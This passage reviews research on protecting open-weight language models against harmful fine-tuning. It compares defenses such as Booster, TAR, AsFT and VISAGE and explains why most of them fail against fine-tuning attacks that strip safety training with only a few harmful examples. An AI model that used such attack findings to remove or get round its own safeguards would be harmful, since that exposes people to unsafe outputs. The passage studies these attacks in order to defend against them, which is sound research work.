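Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on three models, using the published settings. Booster changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1, yet their harm scores stayed at 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

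These attacks were much stronger than the ones Huang and colleagues designed Booster to resist. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the defenses against it. Booster then reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full LoRA attack, the tuned versions still had harm scores of at least 0.82. Booster can thus help a provider that limits its users' training, but it gives almost no protection once the weights are public.

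Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. A 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, which Hossain and colleagues cite, put the best result in outside tests at several hundred steps. *TamperTest*, another framework from 2026, measures safety and ability throughout a fine-tuning run rather than only before and after it. This shows how long a defense lasts, which matters when the defense only delays an attacker.

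*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* conclude that safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning also need testing against tampering that involves no training.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

Qi and colleagues compare these failures with the history of defenses against adversarial images. Researchers repeatedly published defenses that others broke by slightly adapting the attack or correcting its implementation. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defenses only made the gradients useless to the attacker, and that the networks were still easy to fool once the attacker worked around these "obfuscated gradients". TAR's early instability is similar, because it disrupts training without removing what the attacker wants to recover.

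Image researchers eventually got a common test, AutoAttack, which works within a fixed limit on how much an image may change. TamperBench has no equivalent limit on changes to the weights, and no set of attacks can cover everything someone with the weights might do. Qi and colleagues suggest developers state exactly which attacks a defense should withstand. They cite burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means the safe withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes.

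### The safety basin

A measurement that predicted how a model would respond to harmful fine-tuning would save much of this testing. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, proposed one based on flatness. They moved a model's weights θ in a random direction d and measured

S(θ + αd)

where S is the attack success rate on 80 harmful prompts. They scaled each layer of d to the length of that layer's weights, as Wu, Xia and Wang had done for image classifiers, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10%.

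Peng and colleagues tested four aligned chat models, and all of them stayed about as safe as before within some distance of their original weights, a region the paper calls a safety basin. Outside it, safety collapsed abruptly, while general ability declined gradually as the weights moved further away.

Their VISAGE score summarizes the basin in one number, the average of 100 − S over values of α between −0.5 and 0.5 for three random directions. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer model. The formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds (S = 100), so as written it ignores the width of the basin. A model that is perfectly safe up to α = 0.1 and completely unsafe beyond that scores 100, the same as a model that is safe over the whole range. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work.

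The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default prompt, 85.7 with Llama 2's and 20.8 with no system prompt. The weights were the same in all three cases, and an attacker who has them can choose the prompt.

To test whether VISAGE predicts the effect of harmful fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues trained two models on small sets of harmful examples for five epochs. The table shows attack success on 520 prompts:

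| Model | VISAGE | Before (%) | 10 examples (%) | 50 examples (%) | 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher VISAGE score was slightly safer after each attack, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning. But the differences are at most 4 points, and a random score would rank two models correctly half the time. Ten examples were enough to break both models, so a high VISAGE score does not mean that a model can resist fine-tuning.

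### Why random directions miss the attack

Random weight changes are a poor substitute for harmful fine-tuning, as they were for attacks on image classifiers, because harmful fine-tuning follows the gradient of the harmful loss. In a model with seven billion weights, a random 10% change typically moves the model only about 0.00012% along that gradient. Fine-tuning that changes the weights by just 0.01%, all in that direction, moves it 84 times as far.

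Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path that training takes, so Peng and colleagues plotted fine-tuning along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Each epoch of harmful training moved the model further along this line until it left the safe region. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept the model safe, but an attacker has no reason to add them.

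Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how much the size of the basin depends on direction. They defined the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base model, and the harmful direction as the change produced by harmful fine-tuning. The table shows the largest relative change that each model tolerated before becoming unsafe:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
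|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin. Gemma-2 tolerated a larger change than Llama-2 in the alignment direction but a smaller one in the harmful direction, so robustness in one direction does not predict robustness in another.

Their defense, AsFT, tries to keep the user's fine-tuning inside the basin. It splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and minimizes

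task loss + λ‖perpendicular part‖²

With 1,000 examples from a news classification task, 20% of them harmful, AsFT reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's harmful score from 46.8% to 6.0% and kept accuracy on the task about the same. Like Antibody's example weights, AsFT's penalty works only if the provider controls the fine-tuning.

These results do not show that the alignment direction itself matters. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 with the alignment direction. If that direction is a single vector, the perpendicular part contains all but 0.00004% of a harmful update's squared length, so penalizing that part is almost the same as penalizing any movement away from the aligned weights. The near absence of movement along the alignment direction would also explain why penalizing such movement instead did not lower the harmful score. A comparison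 with a plain distance penalty of the same strength would show whether the direction matters.

### VISAGE and defended models

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used VISAGE to compare Vaccine with other methods. Their own method repairs a model after fine-tuning. It raises the loss on harmful answers by moving the weights mainly in directions where the loss on the user's task is flat. SaLoRA, another method in the comparison, adds a fixed module to keep fine-tuning from disturbing the model's safety features. All the models began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and went through fine-tuning on ordinary instructions:

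| Method | VISAGE | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a defense | 21.1 | 24.7 |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3 |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 56.1 | 1.5 |

Vaccine improved slightly on undefended LoRA by both measures. The measures also rank the four methods in the same order, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times. But some agreement is inevitable, because VISAGE averages safety over a range that includes the unchanged weights, so a model that already gives more harmful answers tends to score lower. The sizes of the differences match less closely. Vaccine and SaLoRA are only 3.3 points apart on VISAGE, yet Vaccine gave harmful answers almost six times as often as SaLoRA.

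Bach and colleagues measured both columns after harmless fine-tuning and did not then subject the models to harmful fine-tuning. Their comparison therefore shows how safe the models were and how well they tolerated random changes, but not whether VISAGE predicts resistance to harmful training.

BECON's results suggest that flatness may not be a reliable measure of safety. BECON tolerated random weight changes much better than Booster, but it gave no better protection when an attacker trained the released weights on harmful data for ten epochs or more.
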